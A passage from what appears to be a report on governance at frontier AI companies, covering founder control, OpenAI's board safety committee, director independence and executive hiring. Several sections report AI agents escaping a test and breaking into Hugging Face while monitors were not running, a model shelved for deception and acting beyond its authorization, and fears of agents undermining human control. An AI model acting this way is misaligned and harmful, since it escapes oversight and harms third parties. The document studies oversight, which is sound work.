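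But a founder can use this protection to move faster instead. SpaceX's founder has almost complete protection from investors, yet the company advertised its speed to them, saying in its prospectus that it had developed leading models "at a far faster rate of innovation than others". A prospectus is partly a sales document, so this does not prove that xAI neglected safety.

Institutional investors mostly object to founder control because it weakens their own rights. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) told SpaceX that votes should be proportional to ownership, a principle it has supported since 1985. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which investors criticized SpaceX for combining Musk's control with mandatory arbitration of shareholders' claims. These complaints are reasonable from people whose money is at risk, but they are a weaker argument about AI safety, because shareholders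 might use equal votes to demand faster releases. At Meta, outside shareholders cast most of their votes against even the proposal on AI data.

The more serious problem is that nobody can correct a founder's mistakes. Musk might be the right person to run xAI today but not in ten years, after the technology or his judgement has changed. SpaceX's directors could not remove him even if they all agreed that he had become dangerous. His control might also pass to his family, because he can transfer Class B shares to relatives and the shares keep their extra votes. Investors who trust Musk's judgement might therefore have to depend on relatives who have never run an AI company.

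Alphabet has a less extreme version of this problem, because its founders have to agree with each other and can dismiss the chief executive they hired. A time limit on supervoting shares would also reduce the risk and still protect a founder for several years. In a 2024 post quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026), Musk argued for less control than he now has. He said he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes before making it a leader in AI, which would be "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned".

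## Can a board's safety committee stop a model from being released?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block the release of a model that the chief executive wants to sell, a power that directors at Meta and SpaceX lack in practice. But there is no public sign that the committee made OpenAI's best-known decision to withhold a model, and OpenAI's most serious safety failure of 2026 happened during testing, before there was a release the committee could have blocked.

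### From advice to a veto

OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, two months after Altman regained his board seat. Roth, in *OpenAI has a new safety team*, reported that Altman was leading it. Carrier Management (2024) reported that three other directors, Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, would lead it with him, and that it would make recommendations to the board. OpenAI also put five of its technical managers on the committee, so six of the nine members worked for the company they were reviewing.

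In September 2024 OpenAI made its safety committee an independent committee of the board, with no executives and with Zico Kolter as chair. Company leaders were to brief the members on safety tests before each major release, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their concerns. Five months later, in a document for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay releases as the committee's own. The agreements with the attorneys general in October 2025 kept the committee at the Foundation and confirmed that it could halt releases.

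| Date | Members | OpenAI employees | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and five technical managers | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| September 2024 | Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman | None | 1 of 4 |
| September 2026 | The same four, if none has left, and Paul Christiano | None | 2 of 5 |

The committee lost most of its technical knowledge when it became independent. Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, knows a great deal about computer security, and D'Angelo has run technology companies. But for two years Kolter was the only career AI researcher on the committee.

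OpenAI has not published the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority or the contract that gives it a right of approval. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers. The article's examples ranged from a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

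Under ordinary Delaware rules, a board can also change who sits on its committees. If the safety committee blocked a very profitable model, six of the Foundation's 11 directors could presumably replace its members, unless the unpublished resolution prevents this. Nine of the 11 also sit on the board of the business that would lose the profit. Replacing the committee during a dispute would alarm two attorneys general, so the other directors would probably try persuasion first.

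### The committee's record

On 12 May 2026, Kolter gave the fullest public account of the committee's decisions when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, reported his testimony that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, he added that the committee had asked for more information "in many other times as well", and that those requests had also delayed models. He said nobody had resisted when the committee used its authority.

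This is good evidence that the power is real, since Kolter was testifying under oath about events that many OpenAI employees would remember. But outsiders don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed as a result. A three-day wait to finish a test would be a much weaker precedent than three months spent retraining a model. Managers may have put up no resistance because they respect the committee, or because it never asked them to give up much.

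Kolter also testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. They report to the company's managers, while the committee's part-time members have no publicly known staff. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, at no cost, but the agreement covering this support is not public. A committee without its own staff can ask good questions about a safety report, but it would struggle to repeat the tests or find out what the report left out.

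### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

The power to stop a release was of no use here, because nobody was proposing one. The important decisions concerned testing, and OpenAI's employees made them. Not For Private Gain compiled a chronology, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures. By May a team had noticed that agents OpenAI intended to keep apart were communicating, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.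 OpenAI took about a week after the attack to realize that its own models had carried it out, and by then Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in.

The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the members could probably have ordered a halt in May or June if they had known enough. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told them about the earlier warnings. It seems more likely that nobody did, because employees who didn't see the significance of the warnings had little reason to pass them on to directors, and the committee's briefings were built around major releases, while this was a test. In that case, the committee lacked information it needed to do its job. If the members were told, they misjudged the danger as badly as the staff did.

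OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a TechCrunch story, reported on 10 September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a request for his views. His silence left the public with only management's account of what the committee was doing, though directors often stay quiet during an investigation.

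### The release of Astra

OpenAI's next major release, Astra, is a better test of the committee, because the committee did have the final say on it. Astra had taken no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical cyber capabilities" and slowed its development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This was in line with the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities that Fortune (2026) noted is voluntary. In it, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

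OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented the slowdown as a response to the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the pause and new security rules. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI released Astra that week.

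The committee therefore presumably approved Astra about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model became this capable, but had improvised the safeguards when it needed them. The lack of a written standard also made the committee's job harder, because its members had to decide what the standard should be as well as whether Astra's safeguards met it. Only one of them was an AI researcher, and the company was eager to release the model.

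Later evidence gives some reason to doubt the decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the released version of Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, and the committee may have seen protections that outsiders could not, or asked for changes before it agreed. OpenAI has not published its reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review was demanding.

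### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, about a week after Astra's release, and can also observe OpenAI Group's board meetings. He previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, "including OpenAI", were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He expected that AI could soon automate AI research, which might speed up progress so much that developers could not keep the resulting systems safe. He also worried that current training rewards agents in ways that could lead them to undermine human control and hide what they had done, and he thought recent incidents had made this concern more than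 theoretical.

Christiano took the seat because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". A developer can slow down, share evidence about its safeguards and help set common standards without waiting for a law. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify, a standard that is still hard to apply to the committee's own work.

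He joined while still working for the government. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement described him as a current senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. It said he would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His recusal addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, a director of OpenAI helping the government test models made by OpenAI or its rivals. But it also means the government loses his help with work he was especially qualified to do.

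Christiano has continued to speak publicly about the risks since his appointment. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, stressing that these were rough personal estimates. Two months later, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported the higher figure, though the two estimates may not describe the same outcome. Christiano also said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". OpenAI has not announced that it will stop. Christiano is one of five committee members and cannot impose his view on the others, and the committee's known powers apply much more clearly to releasing a model than to a whole line of research.

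### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said in a statement that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

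The public evidence suggests that management made the decision. Jain, an executive, explained it, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported it as the company's choice. Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral". OpenAI has not attributed any part of the decision to the committee, though it would have had good reason to do so. Two attorneys general were watching how well the Foundation supervised the business, and OpenAI's critics were asking for evidence that the committee mattered.

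The committee may still have had some influence. Managers who expect a refusal may withdraw a model before they have to ask for approval, and Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee often slows releases just by requesting more data. Christiano had also been a member for almost three weeks. But it is at least as likely that OpenAI's managers did not want another serious incident two months after the last one.

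The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that no private company should decide alone whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough to release. That objection would apply even if the committee had made the decision. Its members can be more cautious than Altman, but they are directors of the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so they are not a substitute for a regulator.

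### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic divides safety oversight between its board's safety and risk committee and an executive, the responsible scaling officer. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, this officer and the chief executive decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need either's consent. A director who disagreed would have had to persuade the rest of the board to step in.

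Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, became the responsible scaling officer that month. He understands the models far better than most directors could. But he is also one of the seven co-founders who jointly control the Class F votes, and his shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, before the gifts he has pledged. Even if he is sincere about safety, he may find it difficult to stop Anthropic's main product.

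Of Anthropic's six directors in October 2026, only Dario Amodei had worked as an AI researcher. The board's safety and risk committee can therefore either include Amodei, the chief executive whose decisions it reviews, or have no AI researcher. Anthropic could solve this by doing what OpenAI did with Kolter and Christiano, and the vacancy on its board gave the trust a chance to do so.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded to the danger in August 2026 by pausing some of its work, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it to carry on. This difference is weak evidence about which company has the better committee, because OpenAI had just suffered the more serious incident and Anthropic's safeguards may have been better.

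At Google DeepMind, employees do most of this work. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company said internal bodies such as its Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council would review its plans when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder and leading scientist, led the AGI Safety Council at the time. These councils have plenty of technical expertise, but their members work for the company, and they are separate from Alphabet's board and its Risk and Compliance Committee. Meta's framework from the same year likewise left the decision to senior managers, who work for Zuckerberg.

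Among these companies, OpenAI comes closest to combining independence with expertise. The two AI researchers on its committee do not work for the business and are not paid to make the model succeed, but they depend on the business for information about what happens inside it.

### How directors find out what is happening

Most of a safety committee's information comes from management. At OpenAI, executives brief its members before a major release, and employees in the company's Safety Advisory Group judge whether a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds. This is efficient because the people who ran the tests know the most about them, but the same managers want to release the model and choose what goes into the briefing. Dupré reported that Murati testified that Altman had misled her about a safety review while she was chief technology officer, and an outside director would have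 had less chance than she did of noticing.

The teams that produce these reports can also change without the committee's involvement. Kolter told the court in May that a preparedness team handled the company's framework on dangerous capabilities. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July, but the company said that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The head of safety systems also announced his departure that month. A committee with its own staff would be less affected by such changes.

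Outside evaluators can check what managers report. After the break-in, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They had no product to sell, but they needed OpenAI's permission to see its records. Not For Private Gain noted that the voluntary Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with California law, and can be fined for breaking, says only that it "may" seek outside input. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company will continue to use both, so it may keep seeking outside tests even though its legally enforceable commitment is weaker.

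Internal auditors could make a committee less dependent on both managers and outsiders. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued for them in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). In the model he borrowed from other industries, the teams that build a product manage its risks day to day, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge those teams, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The auditors are employees but report directly to the board, so that the executives they examine cannot easily suppress their findings.

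The July incident shows what such auditors might have caught. In March 2026, OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring models used inside the company, but it later admitted that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An auditor could have found this gap without foreseeing the attack, by asking for a list of current tests and checking which of them had monitoring. The auditor could then have told the committee in June that OpenAI's practice did not match its stated policy.

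Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows work, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognize bad practices. The last problem is especially serious in AI, where people with the necessary skills can usually earn more by building models. An audit team that only checked whether staff had filled in the right forms might give directors false confidence. Still, a few capable auditors would be a modest expense for a company of OpenAI's size, and their main job would be to keep the committee informed.

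Schuett also suggested that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. Employees often know about a problem long before it appears in a formal report, and some now take their concerns outside the company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reported that Coxon and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council in October, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was. Public testimony informs lawmakers, but it is a poor way for a safety committee to learn about its own company, because the employee has already left and can no longer report what happens there.

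### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

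The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that trains powerful models has good reasons to control sensitive information, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule while trying to help an evaluator. Managers can also enforce a rule more strictly against people who have criticized them. Outsiders, and probably most OpenAI employees, can't settle the question without seeing what the researchers shared and how OpenAI has treated similar cases.

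That uncertainty is enough to make staff more careful. An engineer who notices that a test is running without monitoring may want to tell an outside evaluator. If three colleagues have just been fired over how they handled information, the engineer may ask a manager for permission first, or say nothing. The evaluator would then know less, and so would any director who relied on the evaluator's report. Staff would still fear being fired, even though legal protection for whistleblowers may help them afterward.

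The committee could reduce this fear by telling employees exactly what they may share with evaluators and giving them a direct way to contact its members. It could also review any dismissal of a safety researcher before it takes effect, which would protect OpenAI too if the dismissal was justified. The anonymous hotline the board set up in 2024 is a start, but it will help the committee only if someone outside management reads the messages and passes on the ones about safety.

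## How independent are the independent directors?

A director can be legally independent and still stand to gain or lose a lot from what an AI company does. Under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, directors fail the independence test if the company has employed them in the past three years, or has paid them more than $120,000 in any 12 months of that period, not counting fees for board service. Directors who are executives of another organisation also fail if payments between it and the company exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue for the year or $200,000, whichever is higher.

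At a large AI developer, 5% of revenue can be billions of dollars. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. A company whose chief executive sat on Anthropic's board could buy more than $3 billion worth of AI from it each year before that director automatically failed the independence test. The board must also be satisfied that no other relationship would interfere with a director's judgement, but that requires directors to judge a colleague.

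The rules exist mainly to protect shareholders from directors who are too close to management, so Nasdaq does not treat owning shares as a bar to independence. That makes sense for preventing excessive executive pay, but less sense for preventing the release of an unsafe model that would sell well, because a director with a large shareholding would share management's reason to release it. The rules also don't cover future employment, so someone who hopes to work for the company next year can count as independent, although someone who worked there two years ago cannot.

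### OpenAI's directors and their own businesses

OpenAI has not listed its shares, and its own board decides which directors are independent. Four of OpenAI Group's nine directors lead companies that buy, resell or compete with OpenAI's products, and a fifth invests in the kind of infrastructure that AI developers rent.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, co-founded Sierra in 2023 to sell customer-service AI agents to other businesses. Sierra builds these agents on models from several developers, including OpenAI, so it would benefit from cheaper OpenAI models but could lose customers if OpenAI released a customer-service product. As chair, Taylor also influences what the board discusses, which matters as much as the vote.

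Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs Poe, which gives users access to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and others and lets them build their own. OpenAI announced a similar bot-building feature 11 days before D'Angelo and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, which led to speculation about D'Angelo's motives. The evidence doesn't support it. WilmerHale's review found that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and D'Angelo's three colleagues, who had no stake in Poe, voted the same way.

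Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, belongs to the asset manager BlackRock. In 2024 the two joined Microsoft and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, in a partnership to finance data centres and their power supply. Musk's xAI joined in March 2025, two months after Ogunlesi became an OpenAI director. His firm therefore has business ties to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, and to xAI, one of its main rivals. But this kind of deal also gave him the knowledge of infrastructure investment that OpenAI wanted.

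The two bankers run companies that are OpenAI customers. Robin Vince's bank, BNY, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI in February 2025, more than a year before he joined the board, and David Vélez's Nubank has used OpenAI's models in its customer service. These ties seem the least troubling, because the price of AI models has little effect on a large bank's profits. Banks also need secure, reliable software, so their chief executives have a practical reason to ask about safety, though less reason to ask about dangers that would fall mostly on people who are not customers.

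None of this shows that any director has favoured another company over OpenAI.

### Where recusal helps

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means the director tells the board about the interest, leaves the discussion and does not vote. This works well for a single contract. If OpenAI wanted to rent a data centre from one of Ogunlesi's funds, he could leave the room and the other eight directors could decide.

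Recusal works badly for broad decisions. Suppose OpenAI Group's board had to set a policy on what to charge businesses for its models. If Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince all recused themselves, five directors, including Altman, would decide. But the four would probably take part, since the policy would affect many customers and each director's own interest would look minor.

OpenAI once had a stricter rule for one kind of conflict. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it said only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the business. Only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI has since replaced that structure. The rule would not have covered Sierra or Quora anyway, because it applied to stakes in OpenAI itself.

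Outsiders can rarely check whether a director stepped aside, because companies seldom publish their minutes. A share listing would help a little, because US securities law makes listed companies disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed Antonio Gracias's leases with xAI because of rules of this kind. If OpenAI goes public, investors should learn about any large contract with Sierra in which Taylor has such an interest, but they still won't learn what he said in a meeting about prices.

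### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Yasmin Razavi has the clearest financial tie among Anthropic's outside directors. She is a partner at Spark Capital, the venture capital firm that led Anthropic's Series C funding round in 2023, so she has duties to Spark's investors as well as to Anthropic. The tie was public, and preferred shareholders elected her to a seat meant to represent them. Her interest is a problem only if someone counts her as a neutral judge of whether to delay a product.

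The directors elected by the trust have looser ties. Reed Hastings sat on Microsoft's board until 2012 and Facebook's until 2019, too long ago to matter under the exchange's three-year rule. Chris Liddell was once Microsoft's chief financial officer. Anthropic (2026) also listed his seat on the board of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build fusion power plants. AI developers need a lot of electricity, so Anthropic might one day do business with Commonwealth, but there is no sign of a deal. Vas Narasimhan runs Novartis, and Anthropic sells its models to drug companies. If Novartis is or becomes a large customer, his position will be much like Vince's at OpenAI.

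Jay Kreps's independence is the hardest to judge. When he joined the board in 2024, he was chief executive of Confluent, a data infrastructure company. Anthropic said his expertise would be valuable as it built products for business customers, so the overlap between his work and Anthropic's was part of his appeal. *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, still listed him as a director and as Confluent's chief executive on 18 May 2026. He resigned four days later. loops guessed that he had a conflict of interest, but nothing public confirms it.

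If the guess is correct, Kreps was right to leave the board, because his conflict was too broad for recusal. His departure left the trust without a working majority on the board for months. A company that takes conflicts seriously will occasionally lose directors this way, so the trust has good reason to keep candidates ready.

The newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, has a different kind of tie to Anthropic. As senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he helped secure access to Anthropic's Claude for people in the faculty, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Harvard announced on 1 October that he was leaving the role, and Anthropic announced his appointment to the trust less than three weeks later. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

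The newspaper did not allege a conflict, and there is no evidence that Stubbs gained anything from Harvard's use of Claude. The rule against trustees holding equity does not address such a case. As a trustee, he should want Anthropic to behave well even when that reduces its sales, but he may also help shape how Harvard uses the company's products through his committee work. His committee role probably needs more care than his role as trustee. He could stay out of any Harvard decision about which AI company to buy from.

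### Pay, shares and time

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". However, Cory Weinberg of The Information, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported in August 2026 that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but get no shares.

A fixed fee still ties a director's income to the share price far less than stock does. Suppose, hypothetically, that a trustee earns $300,000 a year and a director owns $3 million of the company's shares. If the board delays a model and the share price falls by 10%, the director loses $300,000 and the trustee loses nothing. Large listed companies in the United States usually pay their outside directors partly in shares, as Meta and Alphabet do. Investors like this because it gives directors a reason to care about the company's value, but that same incentive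 makes directors worse placed to judge a decision that would help the public at shareholders' expense.

The trustees' fee creates a weaker pressure. Trustees need their colleagues to reappoint them each year, and Anthropic (2026) says the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". A trustee who values the income therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the other trustees, and perhaps with the company. Longer, non-renewable terms would remove most of this pressure but would make a bad trustee harder to replace.

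Good pay may at least lead trustees to spend more time on the role. Weinberg's source said trustees often attend board meetings, which should give them a much better view of the directors they have to judge.

These directors have little time to spare. Vince, Vélez and Narasimhan each run a large listed company, and the two bankers serve on both of OpenAI's boards. At Meta, Patrick Collison runs Stripe and John Elkann runs Exor. Surveys of American directors usually find that one board takes around 250 hours a year, or roughly five hours a week. That may be enough to prepare for scheduled meetings, but it is not much for following a company whose technology changes every few months. A bank's chief executive also cannot easily set other work aside when an AI developer has an emergency. Studies in other industries have linked overcommitted directors to weaker oversight, though not consistently.

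The trust had the same difficulty in 2026. Kahn reported that Stubbs filled one of two open seats, so the trust had only three members from early August until his appointment in October. Two of them, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, were running other organisations. The three had to find two new trustees and a replacement for Kreps while Anthropic prepared one of the largest share sales in history. This workload probably helps explain the long vacancy on the board, but does not excuse it.

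### Overseers who join management

Since 2025, three people have moved from overseeing one of these companies to working for it.

| Person | Oversight role | Time in that role | New job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | OpenAI director | About 14 months before OpenAI announced the new job | Head of OpenAI's applications business |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Meta director | About 8 months | President and vice chair of Meta |
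| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Anthropic trustee | About 6 months | Chief global affairs officer of Anthropic |

The danger to an overseer's independence is greatest before they move into an executive job at the company. Such a job at a frontier developer can bring shares worth far more than a director's or trustee's fee, and the managers they supervise are the ones who can offer it. Even if nobody proposes a bargain, an overseer who would like the job has a reason to avoid a bitter argument with those managers, and may not notice that this has affected their judgement. Colleagues may also conclude that the company hires agreeable overseers.

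Cuéllar's case shows how close the roles of overseer and executive can be. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported that he would answer to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She also chairs the board. Cuéllar had served on the trust that elects most of the board's members, and was a trustee when it elected Narasimhan and when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause.

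There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company. When he became a trustee in January 2026, he was planning to leave the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institution, and return to Stanford that July to lead two programmes. This suggests that he did not take the seat as a route to a job. But Anthropic's announcement of his new position did not say when the two sides began discussing it, or whether he stepped back from the trust's work while they did. Anthropic could easily have disclosed both, and readers would then know whether he was helping to oversee the company while discussing a job there.

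Powell McCormick's move weakened oversight less, because Meta's board already had little power over Mark Zuckerberg. She joined the board in April 2025, left in December and became president the following month, so she now works for Zuckerberg, whom she was supposed to supervise as a director.

The case for these moves is that former overseers bring useful knowledge into management. Cuéllar knows what worries the trustees and can explain it to his colleagues. Simo had spent more than a year learning how OpenAI's board saw the company. These companies also recruit from the small group of people who understand both advanced AI and large institutions, and a ban on hiring overseers might deter some good candidates from serving as trustees or directors. But the same knowledge could help managers predict the trustees' objections and work around them. How former overseers use it depends largely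 on what their new employer asks for.

A waiting period would reduce the danger before the move. US rules similarly bar an accounting firm, in general, from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the previous year. If Anthropic had a one-year rule for trustees, Cuéllar could not have joined until August 2027, and the company would have needed someone else to run its relations with governments. A milder rule would require overseers to report any job talks immediately and do no oversight work until the talks ended. That seems the least a company should require, particularly when trustees are supposed to be independent of management.

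### People who know enough to object

Directors with no ties to AI would be easy to find, but few of them could tell whether a safety report had left out an important test.

The specialists who could do this have usually worked for the developers, advised them or sold them something. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, which he left in 2024 to work for the US government. Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan, which tests and protects AI systems and has AI developers as its natural customers. Academics can have these ties too. The Harvard Crimson noted that one Harvard professor also works at OpenAI and another does AI research for Google, while the professor who succeeded Stubbs as AI adviser had just spent a year on leave working with Anthropic.

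Anthropic's trust has moved toward people with fewer ties of this kind, while losing technical knowledge. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, commenting before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but loss of control much less well. He noted a partial exception in Ben Bernanke, who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. Bernanke may therefore take the danger more seriously than many engineers do, but concern alone does not enable a trustee to find a model's faults.

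Christiano's position at OpenAI is a reasonable compromise. He knows the company from the inside but no longer works for it, and someone seeking an executive job would be unlikely to criticize the industry as publicly as he has. Few people are like him, so most boards will have to rely on generalists. Any technical advisers those generalists hire would need the same limits on shares and job offers as the directors.

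## Why do AI developers hire executives from platform companies?

Executives make most of the decisions at an AI developer, including budgets, launch dates and which team reports to whom. Choosing executives is therefore part of how a company governs its AI, although shareholders and trustees do not vote on these hires.

Suppose a product head wants to launch on Monday, and the head of safety testing wants two more weeks. If both report to the same product executive, that person can settle the dispute, and the chief executive may never hear about it. If the safety team reports directly to the chief executive, the dispute has to reach the chief executive, and a director is more likely to learn of it.

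Since 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic have filled many senior jobs with people from platform companies, large internet businesses such as Meta, Google, Uber and Salesforce. One reason is that few people outside these companies have run a product as large as ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Critics worry that these executives also bring the platforms' business model, which in Meta's case means holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers.

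### Fidji Simo's job at OpenAI

Fidji Simo spent about a decade at Facebook, now Meta, where she helped launch advertising in the news feed and later ran the Facebook app. She became chief executive of Instacart in 2021 and took it public in 2023. On 7 May 2025, OpenAI, where she was already a director, announced that she would take the new job of CEO of Applications.

In a memo that OpenAI (2025) published that day, Altman told staff that Simo would lead the business and operational teams that bring OpenAI's research to the public. He remained chief executive of the whole company, and the research, computing and safety systems teams still reported directly to him. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI appoints former Instacart, Meta executive Fidji Simo CEO of Applications* (2025) cited a report that finance and product development would move from Altman to Simo.

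The new job put Simo between Altman and three senior executives. *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on her later departure, names them as chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, chief financial officer Sarah Friar and chief product officer Kevin Weil. Two months before the announcement, OpenAI (2025) had expanded Lightcap's role to cover the company's business and day-to-day operations.

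Simo started at OpenAI on 18 August 2025. Field (2025, *Instacart’s former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk*) expected her to lead at least a third of the company. Heath (2025, *OpenAI is looking for an ads chief*) described her role as wider, covering everything except research, infrastructure, consumer hardware and safety.

Simo held the job full-time for less than eight months. On 3 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* reported that she was taking medical leave and that Lightcap was moving to special projects. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took over her product work. On 9 July Simo, by then CEO of AGI Deployment, announced that she would become a part-time adviser because recovery from a chronic illness would take much longer than she had expected (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic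 Illness*).

OpenAI divided Fidji Simo's duties among Brockman, Friar and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI did not plan to replace her. Because Simo left for medical reasons, her exit is not evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in platform experience.

Brockman gained the most from the change. *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes reporting that a later reorganization gave him almost every commercial team and that he now answers only to Altman. A year after OpenAI created a powerful job for an outsider, most of that power belonged to Brockman, a co-founder. He has not been a director since November 2023.

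### How common are these hires?

The table lists OpenAI's main executive hires from platform companies since 2024.

| Executive | Earlier employer | Hired as | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
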